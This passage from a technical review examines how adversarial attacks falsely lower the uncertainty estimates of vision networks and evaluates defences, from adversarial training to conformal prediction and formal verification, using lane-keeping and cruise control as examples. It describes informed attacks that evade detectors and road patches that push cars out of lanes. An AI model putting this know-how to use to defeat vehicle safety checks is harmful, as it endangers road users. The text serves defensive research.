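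The attack on dropout targeted an ordinary softmax probability, without using dropout, but it also degraded the predictive entropy over the dropout passes. SelectiveNet, a network trained to reject images it is likely to get wrong, failed in a similar way. An attacker who knew the weights of a ResNet18-based SelectiveNet raised the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 images from 0.12% to about 8%.

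The attack's one demanding requirement is that the attacker must know the right label or have a good guess at it. This makes it hard to attack thousands of unknown images automatically. It is a much smaller obstacle on the road, where someone designing a patch for a particular stretch can see where the lane lines are.

Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks, with an attacker who knew the network and did not care whether the network's labels were right. They compared dropout used in training, dropout added after training, an ensemble of five networks, and a single-pass method that measures the distance to the nearest class centre. The attacks could falsely lower the uncertainty estimates of all four. On CIFAR-10, an attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ reduced the ensemble's variance to around $10^{-6}$, while the variance of a network trained with dropout fell only to around $10^{-4}$.

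They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned. Without an attack, the unfamiliar images had higher uncertainty, as they should. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, the familiar images came to have the higher uncertainty, so a system that rejected uncertain images would have discarded the familiar ones first.

In a further test, a network labelled every pixel of a photograph. Its uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and where it had missed an object. The most effective attack made the network label almost every pixel as background, with low uncertainty everywhere, including at the missed objects.

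Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust method, but they compared them mainly with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv compared an ensemble with one of its members, and found that even a small ensemble withstood the attack better than a single network and that larger ones did better still. These findings are compatible, since an ensemble can be more robust than a single network but less robust than dropout. Dropout may be more robust because an attacker can prepare for five fixed networks but not for the particular units that dropout will switch off next.

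All this evidence comes from classification and pixel labelling. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest a version for regression that would target the variance, but they did not test it, so these figures don't show how easily an attacker could control $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ for a lane point.

### What a credible test includes

Carlini and Wagner ended with recommendations for testing defences, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them. These recommendations and the later results suggest the following checklist for an uncertainty estimate.

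- The attacker knows the estimator, including its weights and any threshold, and tries to defeat it. Attacks aimed only at the label are a useful start, but the dropout detector caught 95% of those on CIFAR-10 and still failed.
- The test averages over the estimator's randomness. An attack that suits one random choice of units may fail on the next, and the tester could mistake that failure for robustness. The final score should also use fresh random choices.
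- The tester tries several attack strengths. More is not always worse: for one network, Galil and El-Yaniv found more errors among the accepted images at $\epsilon = 0.005$ than at 0.05 once the system accepted over 60% of them.
- The results include false alarms on ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving the share of attacks caught when 1% of ordinary images set off the alarm. For a car that processes 20 frames a second, even 1% means one false alarm every five seconds.
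- The data are harder than MNIST. Another of the ten detectors worked on digits mainly because their borders are almost always black, and it found no difference at all on CIFAR-10.

For lane positions, the tester should also run the attack twice, once to lower the uncertainty and once to raise it, and record the error the attack causes each time. Otherwise, a low uncertainty could mean that the attack did no damage.

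### Does adversarial training protect the uncertainty?

Adversarial training, or training on attacked images with their correct labels, is the standard way to make a network's output more robust. Ledda and colleagues proposed examining it as a defence for the uncertainty estimate too. Galil and El-Yaniv had already tried their attack on one adversarially trained network and found that the training gave no significant protection.

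Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with six existing methods and one of their own, then attacked each version with AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Their main score is the share of all test images that the system accepts but misclassifies, averaged over all acceptance levels.

This score depends on the network's accuracy as well as its uncertainty. If the network gets a share $r$ of the images wrong, accepting the images in random order gives a score of $r/2$, and accepting all the wrong ones last, which is the perfect order, gives $r^2/2$. The last column of the table is the measured score minus the perfect score, which is the part due to poor ordering.

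| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Accepted errors, attacked | With a perfect order | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 0.6 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 1.5 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% | 1.7 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 0.7 |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are later methods that train the network to respond alike to clean and attacked images. Both make the network harder to fool, but the excess more than doubles. This supports the conclusion of Sournac and colleagues that better accuracy under attack can come with a worse ranking of errors. Even a few confident errors can greatly reduce the number of images a system can accept. With a different way of varying the training images, a system that tolerated 5% errors could have accepted only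 26% of the attacked images with TRADES-AWP and 23% with IKL-AT, compared with more than half if the ranking had been perfect.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The existing methods in the table classify about 85% of them correctly, while Galil and El-Yaniv's ResNet18, a smaller network with ordinary training, reached about 95% on the same data set.

### Evidential adversarial training

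The method that Sournac and colleagues propose has the network output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, with one parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images and penalizes evidence for wrong ones. The second penalizes any difference $D$ between the parameters for the clean image and those for the attacked one. $D$ compares the logarithms of the parameters, which limits the attack's influence on both the label and the certainty. If no $\log\alpha_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, the total evidence changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ and each class probability by at most $e^{2\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$, these are changes of at most about 11% and 22%. Training tends to make $\rho$ small but sets no upper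 limit on it for a new attack.

The method is more accurate than standard adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, and it ranks errors about as well. Part of the gain comes from an older technique that also perturbs the weights during training. In one set of tests, removing this technique raised the score for accepted errors, averaged over clean and attacked images, from 6.7% to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% of standard adversarial training.

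The training attack distorts the evidence as well as the label, so the network is trained against a kind of informed attacker. This seems to matter less than expected, since training with an ordinary attack on the label gave a slightly better score for accepted errors, 6.4% instead of 6.7%. The reported test attacks, AutoAttack and PGD, target only the label, so the figures do not show how the ranking would hold up against an attacker who also tries to lower the entropy.

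The method needs only one pass per image, but its accuracy on clean images, 88%, is still well below that of an ordinary network. Like the retraining of CLIP, it makes the output more robust but does not turn the uncertainty into a signal of an attack.

### USAD tests batches of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of recent images differs from a reference set of clean images, rather than judging each image on its own. It compares how widely the network's internal features spread from image to image and how they vary when random noise is added to each image. This is a different kind of uncertainty from $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, and it does not estimate the error in the output.

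For the spread, let $k$ be a similarity between the features of two images that is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they grow apart. The spread of a set and the discrepancy between the two sets are

$$V = 1 - \operatorname{average}_{i \ne j}\, k(x_i, x_j), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = (V_{\text{reference}} - V_{\text{batch}})^2 .$$

If the average similarity is 0.60 in the reference set and 0.45 in the batch, the discrepancy is $(0.60-0.45)^2 = 0.0225$. To decide whether this is unusual, the method pools all the images, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the discrepancy for each split. It flags the batch if the original discrepancy is among the largest 5%. For independent clean images from the same source as the reference set, the false alarm rate is at most 5%. In a test on CIFAR-10, the rate was 3.8%.

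Zhou and colleagues tested an informed attacker, who tried to fool the classifier while keeping the measured discrepancy small. The table shows the share of attacked batches that each version flagged at $\epsilon = 4/255$.

| Measure | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread only | informed | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
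| Response to noise only | PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Response to noise only | informed | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Both | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | informed | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The spread looks perfect until an attacker targets it. Combining the measures helps a great deal, presumably because an attacker struggles to suppress both at once. The history of the dropout detector is a reason for some caution, however, because a more complicated target can also make an attack fail for numerical reasons.

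Attacked images are harder to detect when they are mixed with clean ones. Under ordinary PGD, the combined test flagged 90% of batches of 50 images when 20 were attacked, but only 35% when 10 were. The spread alone flagged 78% of batches with 10 attacked images, so the combined test, which best withstands an informed attacker, is worse at detecting a small number of attacked images.

A road patch appears in many successive frames, which suits a batch test. But at 20 frames a second, 20 images take a second to collect, and the patch of Sato and colleagues took about 0.9 seconds on average to move the car out of its lane. Batches of ten would take half a second, but a 5% false alarm rate would then mean one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

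Successive frames also violate the assumption that images are independent, because frames of the same road look very much alike. If ten such frames have an average similarity of 0.95, their discrepancy from the reference set above is $(0.40-0.05)^2 = 0.12$, several times that of the attacked batch, even though none of them was attacked. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger the test and that the reference set has to represent the conditions of use. They report that one such change was still easy to distinguish from an attack.

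### AEGIS combines several detectors

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) presents a detector for attacks on single images, intended for vision sensors. One network classifies each image as clean or as one of five types of attack. The system also creates ten altered copies, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing the image, and measures how much the predictions and internal features change. An evidential classifier turns these measurements into a final category and an uncertainty.

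On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the AUROC was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, 91.0% for patches and 88.3% for geometric changes such as rotations. The sorting network rejected 3.8% of clean images and missed about 10% of attacked ones. On a car's camera, that rejection rate would discard about three good frames every four seconds. Each image also needs eleven passes through the classifier instead of one, plus the two detection networks.

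These figures come from the five known types of attack that the sorting network trained on, so they don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knows the detector. Boughdiri and colleagues list such adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. Two of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner tested also trained a network to recognize attacks, and caught at least 98% of them on MNIST. An informed attacker defeated both every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

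Boughdiri and colleagues state that the evidential classifier in AEGIS was trained only on clean images, yet it assigns images to five categories of attack. It is hard to see how it could have learned to tell the categories apart without examples of them.

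## Calibrating the estimate and bounding the error

A network can output a total standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ of 0.10 metres and still be off by more than that on half of all frames. Before a planner relies on intervals around the predicted lane position, the designer needs to know their coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Split conformal prediction lets the designer choose the coverage in advance. It does this by comparing $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ with real errors, and it works for any error distribution.

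### Split conformal prediction

The designer sets aside $n$ frames with known lane positions that the network did not train on. For each one, the designer divides the error by the total standard deviation:

$$r_i = \frac{|y_i - \mu_i|}{\sigma_{\text{total},i}} .$$

For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the designer sorts these ratios and sets $q$ to the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new frame is then $\mu \pm q\,\sigma_{\text{total}}$.

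Suppose nine frames give the ratios 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.4. For 80% coverage, the rank is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $q$ is the eighth ratio, 1.7. If a new frame comes from the same source as these nine, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, the ratio is at most 1.7, so the interval contains the true position.

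We can apply this to the invented lane point from earlier, where the attack caused an error of 0.50 metres. When the five passes disagreed, $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ was 0.346 metres, which gives a half-width of 0.59 metres. The interval runs from 1.71 to 2.89 metres and contains the true position of 1.80 metres, which the one-standard-deviation interval missed. When all five passes moved together, $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ stayed at 0.052 metres, so the half-width is only 0.09 metres and the interval misses the true position by 0.41 metres.

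Calibration corrects only the overall scale of the uncertainty. If every $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ were ten times too small, every ratio would be ten times too large and the final intervals would be the same. But the single factor $q$ cannot widen the interval on one frame without widening the others. To cover the case where all passes move together, $q$ would have to be at least 9.6, and the interval on the ordinary frame would then extend half a metre to each side.

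Nine frames are also too few for 95% coverage, which requires at least 19. The calibration would need the tenth of nine ratios, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can be higher or lower. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, note that the coverage for a given set follows a beta distribution under mild conditions. For a target of 80%, the standard deviation of the coverage is 12 percentage points with nine frames and about 1.3 with 999.

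Coverage is also an average over frames. If four fifths of the frames show straights, an interval that contains the true position on 90% of straights but only 40% of bends still has 80% coverage overall. The designer can address this by calibrating separately for each kind of road. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, does this for different operating conditions. A lane line also consists of many points, and 80% coverage of each point does not mean that the whole line lies inside its band 80% of the time. To calibrate for the whole line, the designer can use the largest ratio among the 192 points of each frame as that frame's score.

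### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument holds only if the calibration frames and the new frame are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the frames is equally likely. Independent frames from the same source meet this condition.

An attacker deliberately violates this assumption by changing only the new frame and choosing the change to make the error large. The frame's ratio is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *ConfGuard* states that the interval has no coverage guarantee under attack, and uses it only as a region whose behaviour has been measured on clean data.

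Designers might calibrate on attacked frames instead. This works for future attacks produced the same way, such as patches picked at random from the same collection. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who studies the system and designs a new patch.

Video frames fit the assumption poorly even without an attacker, because neighbouring frames are so alike that their order matters. The batch test of Zhou and colleagues had the same problem. Ten thousand frames from five drives hold much less information than ten thousand separate scenes. If the designer shuffles these frames and uses half for calibration and half for testing, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the calibration set. The measured coverage will then look right, but coverage on a new drive may be wrong. Taking one frame from each of many separate drives avoids this.

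### Enlarging the threshold for an assumed attack

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) restores the guarantee for attacks up to a chosen size. If no such attack can raise a frame's score by more than $M$, the designer can add $M$ to the threshold. Any frame that scored below the old threshold before the attack will then score below the new one after it, so coverage cannot fall below the target.

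For an ordinary network, nobody knows $M$. Gendler and colleagues therefore average the score over many copies of the image with random noise:

$$\tilde S(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_v\big[S(x+v,\,y)\big]\Big), \qquad M = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}} .$$

Here $S$ is a score between 0 and 1, $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, and $\epsilon$ is the upper limit on the attack's length, $\|\delta\|_2$. If the noise is large compared with the attack, noisy copies of the clean and attacked images have nearly the same distribution, so their average scores cannot differ much.

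They worked with classifiers, where the output is a set of labels and a smaller set is more informative. The score was one minus the label's probability, and they set $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 2\epsilon$, so $M$ was 0.5. Suppose the ordinary threshold is an average score of 0.80. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.84$, adding $M$ raises the threshold to 1.34, which corresponds to a score of 0.91. The set then includes every label with an average probability of at least 9%, instead of 20%.

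With a target of 90%, attacks reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. Averaging over noisy copies of each image, with networks trained on noisy images, restored coverage to between 87% and 88% before any change to the threshold. Enlarging the threshold raised it slightly above 90%. Most of the gain in coverage therefore came from the smoothing, while the guarantee came from the larger threshold. The method needed 256 passes through the network per image, or 64 on ImageNet.

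Gendler and colleagues assumed small attacks, in which the change to an image has a length of at most 0.125 for CIFAR and 0.25 for ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, 0.125 is about half a grey level for each colour value. Gendler and colleagues warn that the prediction sets may lose their coverage if the real attack exceeds the assumed limit.

The original guarantee also had a gap, because the proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, while the program averages only a few hundred copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) closed the gap with a corrected version called RSCP+. The correction widens the sets further, and *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) found that RSCP+ returned every possible label on all three data sets tested,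 which made coverage 100% but the sets uninformative. Yan and colleagues had expected large sets and proposed two ways to shrink them, one of which transforms the scores after training.

### One noisy copy

Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid the average altogether. They calibrate on one noisy copy of each image, process one noisy copy of the new image, and aim for a higher coverage than they need. For noise with a normal distribution, the level to aim for is

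$$1-\alpha' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\right).$$

To keep 90% coverage under an attack whose norm is half the noise's standard deviation, the designer calibrates for 96.3%. The method also works for regression because it bounds the probability of coverage rather than the score. In the lane example, suppose the nine ratios came from noisy frames and the attack's norm is at most 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. To keep 80% coverage, the designer calibrates for 89.3%, which raises $q$ from 1.7 to the ninth ratio, 2.4.

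With a $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ of 0.052 metres, the half-width would still be only 0.12 metres. This is compatible with the guarantee, which implies that an attack within the limit can cause a half-metre error with such a small $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ on at most one frame in five, averaged over frames and noise. An attack that does so more often than that must be larger than the designer assumed.

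Zargarbashi and colleagues report label sets about as small as those of an earlier method that needs 70 to 110 passes per image. Their coverage guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it, so the system has to draw new noise for each frame.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) extend the idea to a different guarantee, the robustness certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a given limit changes an image's label. Obtaining a certificate usually takes about 2,000 noisy passes. They replace most of these passes with a check that needs little computation, calibrated so that in at most 5% of cases, on average, it approves a label that an attack has changed. The calibration images need no labels, and only the clean version of the new image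 has to be exchangeable with them.

On ImageNet, with an attack limit of 0.14, the full certificate approved 70% of images and the faster check approved 56%, with a measured error of 2.3%. The faster check needs one pass instead of 1,950. Both methods need another 50 passes to choose the label, so the check reduces the total number of passes by a factor of 39. Running the full certificate only on images that the check rejected raised the share approved to 72%, but took an average of 829 passes per image.

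All of these methods treat images one at a time. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) mentions work on guarantees for sequences of predictions, which would suit video better.

### Formal bounds on the output

Formal verification bounds the largest error that any permitted attack could cause. Given a set of possible inputs, it computes a range that is certain to contain every output of the network. This calculation does not use the uncertainty estimate, so the range holds however small $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is.

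The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that doubles it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The ranges always contain the true value but quickly become too wide. Suppose two units both copy that pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies as independent.

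Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, start with such intervals and tighten them. For selected units, they solve an optimization problem that includes the equations of the preceding few layers, which restores some of the lost connections. Including all the layers would give tighter intervals but take too long.

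The experiments used three small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even and differ only in the last layer. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01. The table gives the guaranteed limits on the change in the output for 100 test images.

| Last layer | Range of normal outputs | Average limits | Widest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation function | −0.09 to 1.19 | −0.10 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.29 |
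| ReLU | −2.12 to 1.23 | −0.19 to 0.19 | −0.47 to 0.51 |
| Sigmoid | −15.9 to 14.7 | −2.23 to 1.80 | −4.88 to 2.90 |

In the first network, the widest limits span 42% of the normal range, although a change of 0.01 is hard to see. Wang and colleagues suspect that the method overestimates the possible error, so a real attack may do much less damage.

The next step is to find out whether a controller can live with the error. Wang and colleagues calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after each control step. A one-dimensional version for a car shows how this works. Let $z_k$ be the car's distance from the lane centre, and suppose the controller removes a fifth of the distance it perceives at each step. If that perception is off by at most $\eta$, then

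$$z_{k+1} = z_k - 0.2\,(z_k + \text{error}), \qquad |z_{k+1}| \le 0.8\,|z_k| + 0.2\,\eta .$$

A car that starts in the centre therefore always stays within $\eta$ of it. With $\eta = 0.60$ metres, the car stays within the 0.735 metres that Sato and colleagues allow on a highway, but it could exceed the 0.285 metres they allow on a local road.

Wang and colleagues analysed an electric motor in this way, with a limit of 0.5 on its speed and current and a perception error of up to 0.05 in each. All four controllers were stable, meaning that they eventually bring the motor to rest. The analysis proved three of them safe for the next 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, but not the fourth. For one of those three, the proof worked with an error of 0.05 but failed at 0.1 and above.

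These results rest on the strong assumptions that the attacker stays within the input limit and that the perception network is exactly right on unaltered images. The second assumption is false for any real network, though Wang and colleagues say that a known bound on its ordinary errors could be added. They also tested perception and control separately, and never controlled the motor from camera images. Their method analyses the inputs around one image at a time. Proving a bound for all possible images in advance is NP-hard, which in practice limits such proofs to small, simple networks.

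### Verified bounds inside a conformal interval

Conformal prediction can supply what formal verification lacks, an allowance for the network's ordinary errors. Jeary and colleagues combine the two, in what they present as the first robust conformal method for regression. In terms of a lane point, the verifier finds the lowest and highest position the network could predict for any image within the attack limit of the received one, and the largest $\sigma_{\text{total}}$. The interval becomes

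$$\big[\mu_{\min} - q\,\sigma_{\max},\ \ \mu_{\max} + q\,\sigma_{\max}\big].$$

The clean image is one of the images within the limit, so this interval contains the clean image's interval, which has the promised coverage.

Unlike a multiple of $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, this interval works even when the attack shifts the predictions from all passes together. Suppose the network predicts 2.30 metres for the attacked image, and the verifier finds that positions from 1.70 to 2.90 metres and a standard deviation of up to 0.06 metres are possible. With $q = 1.7$, the interval runs from 1.60 to 3.00 metres and contains the true position of 1.80 metres. But it is 1.40 metres wide in a 3.60-metre lane, and would be about as wide for an unattacked frame.

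Jeary and colleagues' regression networks predict the total reward in simple simulated games. They output a lower and an upper quantile, whereas the lane network outputs a mean and a variance. The table shows the results for one game under FGSM. Verification can run on each new input, or once on the calibration inputs, where it raises the threshold.

| Attack size | Ordinary: coverage | Ordinary: length | Verified per input: coverage | Verified per input: length | Verified at calibration: coverage | Verified at calibration: length |
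|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.1% | 0.480 | 92.8% | 0.605 | 91.0% | 0.534 |
| 0.02 | 83.4% | 0.484 | 95.1% | 0.673 | 92.3% | 0.606 |
| 0.04 | 74.5% | 0.490 | 98.5% | 0.855 | 96.6% | 0.806 |

The ordinary interval hardly gets longer as the attack gets stronger, while its coverage drops by 13 percentage points. The verified intervals keep their coverage but are 64% to 74% longer at the strongest attack. In the other two games, the ordinary interval's coverage at that strength is 77% and 84%, while coverage for both verified versions stays above 92%.

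For image classifiers, the price was higher compared with the benefit. The target was again 90%.

| Method | CIFAR-10: coverage | CIFAR-10: labels in set | CIFAR-100: coverage | CIFAR-100: labels in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.8% | 1.7 | 89.0% | 6.7 |
| RSCP+ | 100% | 10 | 100% | 100 |
| RSCP+ with transformed scores | 98.3% | 8.4 | 92.5% | 26.4 |
| Verified per image | 98.6% | 4.5 | 97.1% | 22.5 |
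| Verified at calibration | 99.5% | 5.0 | 98.3% | 23.7 |

These attacks were so weak that ordinary conformal prediction lost only one or two percentage points of coverage. To restore that coverage, the verified sets had to be about three times as large, and their coverage was well above the target.

Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds on the larger CIFAR-100 network. A car that processes 20 frames a second has 0.05 seconds for each one. Verifying during calibration avoids this delay while driving, but the designer then has to fix the attack size in advance. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that exact verification becomes infeasible for large networks and that the faster methods give bounds too loose to be useful.

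A network can also be built to limit how much its output changes for a given change in the input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses such networks to calculate how far the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction could fall, for every attack size at once. This gives the designer a bound on the lost coverage while keeping the intervals short.

### Adaptive cruise control

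Two studies from the University of Michigan use an ensemble's uncertainty to control a car's speed. The car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from two front cameras, and a model predictive controller sets its acceleration. Uncertainty is easier to use here than in lane centring because the car can err in a safe direction, by dropping back when its distance estimate is uncertain.

*Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (Li, Tseng et al., 2024) combines six networks with variance outputs using the law of total variance. It assumes normally distributed errors and requires the car to keep its minimum distance with a probability of 80% one second ahead, 60% two seconds ahead and 40% three seconds ahead. The predicted distance must therefore exceed the minimum by $0.84\,\sigma$, $0.25\,\sigma$ and $-0.25\,\sigma$, respectively. The last margin is negative, so at three seconds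 a more uncertain estimate permits a shorter predicted distance. The controller replans every half second, which limits the harm.

In 56 simulated drives behind cars with recorded real-world speeds, the time to collision was above four seconds most of the time. When a red fire truck in heavy rain replaced the familiar black sedan, the variance rose and the car drove more slowly than its set speed. The experiments did not include any attack.

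The follow-up, *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* by Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), replaces the normal distribution with the conformal ratios described above. It uses three networks and 10,000 calibration frames from a simulator. The researchers argue that fixed simulator settings make the frames independent and identically distributed. Their argument applies to the calibration frames, but not to the frames the car receives in sequence as it drives.

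The controller also needs the difference in speed between the two cars, which it calculates from two successive distances. Both intervals have to contain the true distance, so the guarantee falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, or from 80% to 60% in the example. The uncertainty grows as the controller predicts further ahead. If the two distances are taken one second apart, each with a $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ of 0.5 metres, and $q$ is 1.7, the half-width is 0.85 metres now and 5.95 metres three seconds ahead. The calculation also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, which is false if it brakes suddenly.

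The controller chooses $q$ at every step. It looks for a comfortable acceleration that leaves room for the largest possible $q$, then reads the corresponding probability from the calibration ratios. With the nine ratios from earlier, $q = 2.0$ would cover eight and give a guarantee of 60%. If there is no room at all, the car brakes as hard as it can. However, the conformal guarantee applies to a level chosen in advance. A level that depends on the current image needs a further argument, which the paper does not give.

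The researchers tested the estimate under attack by altering both camera images with FGSM. The intervals widened as the attack grew stronger, and the researchers conclude that the method quantifies uncertainty reliably even under attack. They support this with plots but do not report how often the intervals contained the true distance on attacked frames.

The choice of attack may also explain part of the widening. FGSM here increases the Gaussian loss, which rises with the variance wherever the error is smaller than the predicted standard deviation. The attack therefore works partly by raising the variance. An attacker who wanted the network to place the car ahead too far away and still report a narrow interval would choose a different objective.

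Li and colleagues demonstrated the complete car in ordinary and unfamiliar conditions, but not under attack. In one simulated drive, it started too close to the car ahead, braked hard and was back at a safe distance after two seconds. The networks take about 14 milliseconds per frame and the controller takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real use.

### Comparing the guarantees

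Every guarantee against an attacker assumes a limit on how much the attacker changes the image, and the limits in these studies are far too small for a road patch. Suppose a patch covers 5,000 pixels of the camera image and changes each of their three colour values by 0.2. The change has a Euclidean length of $0.2\sqrt{15{,}000} \approx 24.5$, about a hundred times the limit that Gendler and colleagues assumed for ImageNet. Noise twice as strong as such an attack would hide the road completely.

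A verifier could use a more suitable set, such as every image in which the pixels of one stretch of road take any ordinary shade of grey. Each pixel's range would then be much wider than the 0.01 that Wang and colleagues allowed, and their bounds were already loose at 0.01. The patch could also lie anywhere on the road, so the analysis would have to cover each position.

| Route | What it guarantees | Against whom | Cost on each frame |
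|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction, as in the cruise control study | The interval contains the true value in a chosen share of frames, on average | Nobody who alters the images | Almost nothing beyond computing $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ |
| Robust conformal prediction with random noise | The same share, on average over frames and noise | An attacker within the assumed limit who cannot predict the noise | One pass to several hundred, and wider intervals |
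| Robust conformal prediction with a verifier | The same share, on average over frames | Any attacker within the assumed limit | Up to several seconds for small networks, or no extra time if verified at calibration, and wider intervals |
| Formal output bounds with reachable sets | The system stays safe for a set time | Any attacker within the assumed limit, if perception is otherwise exact and the model of the vehicle is right | Many optimization problems, feasible only for small networks |
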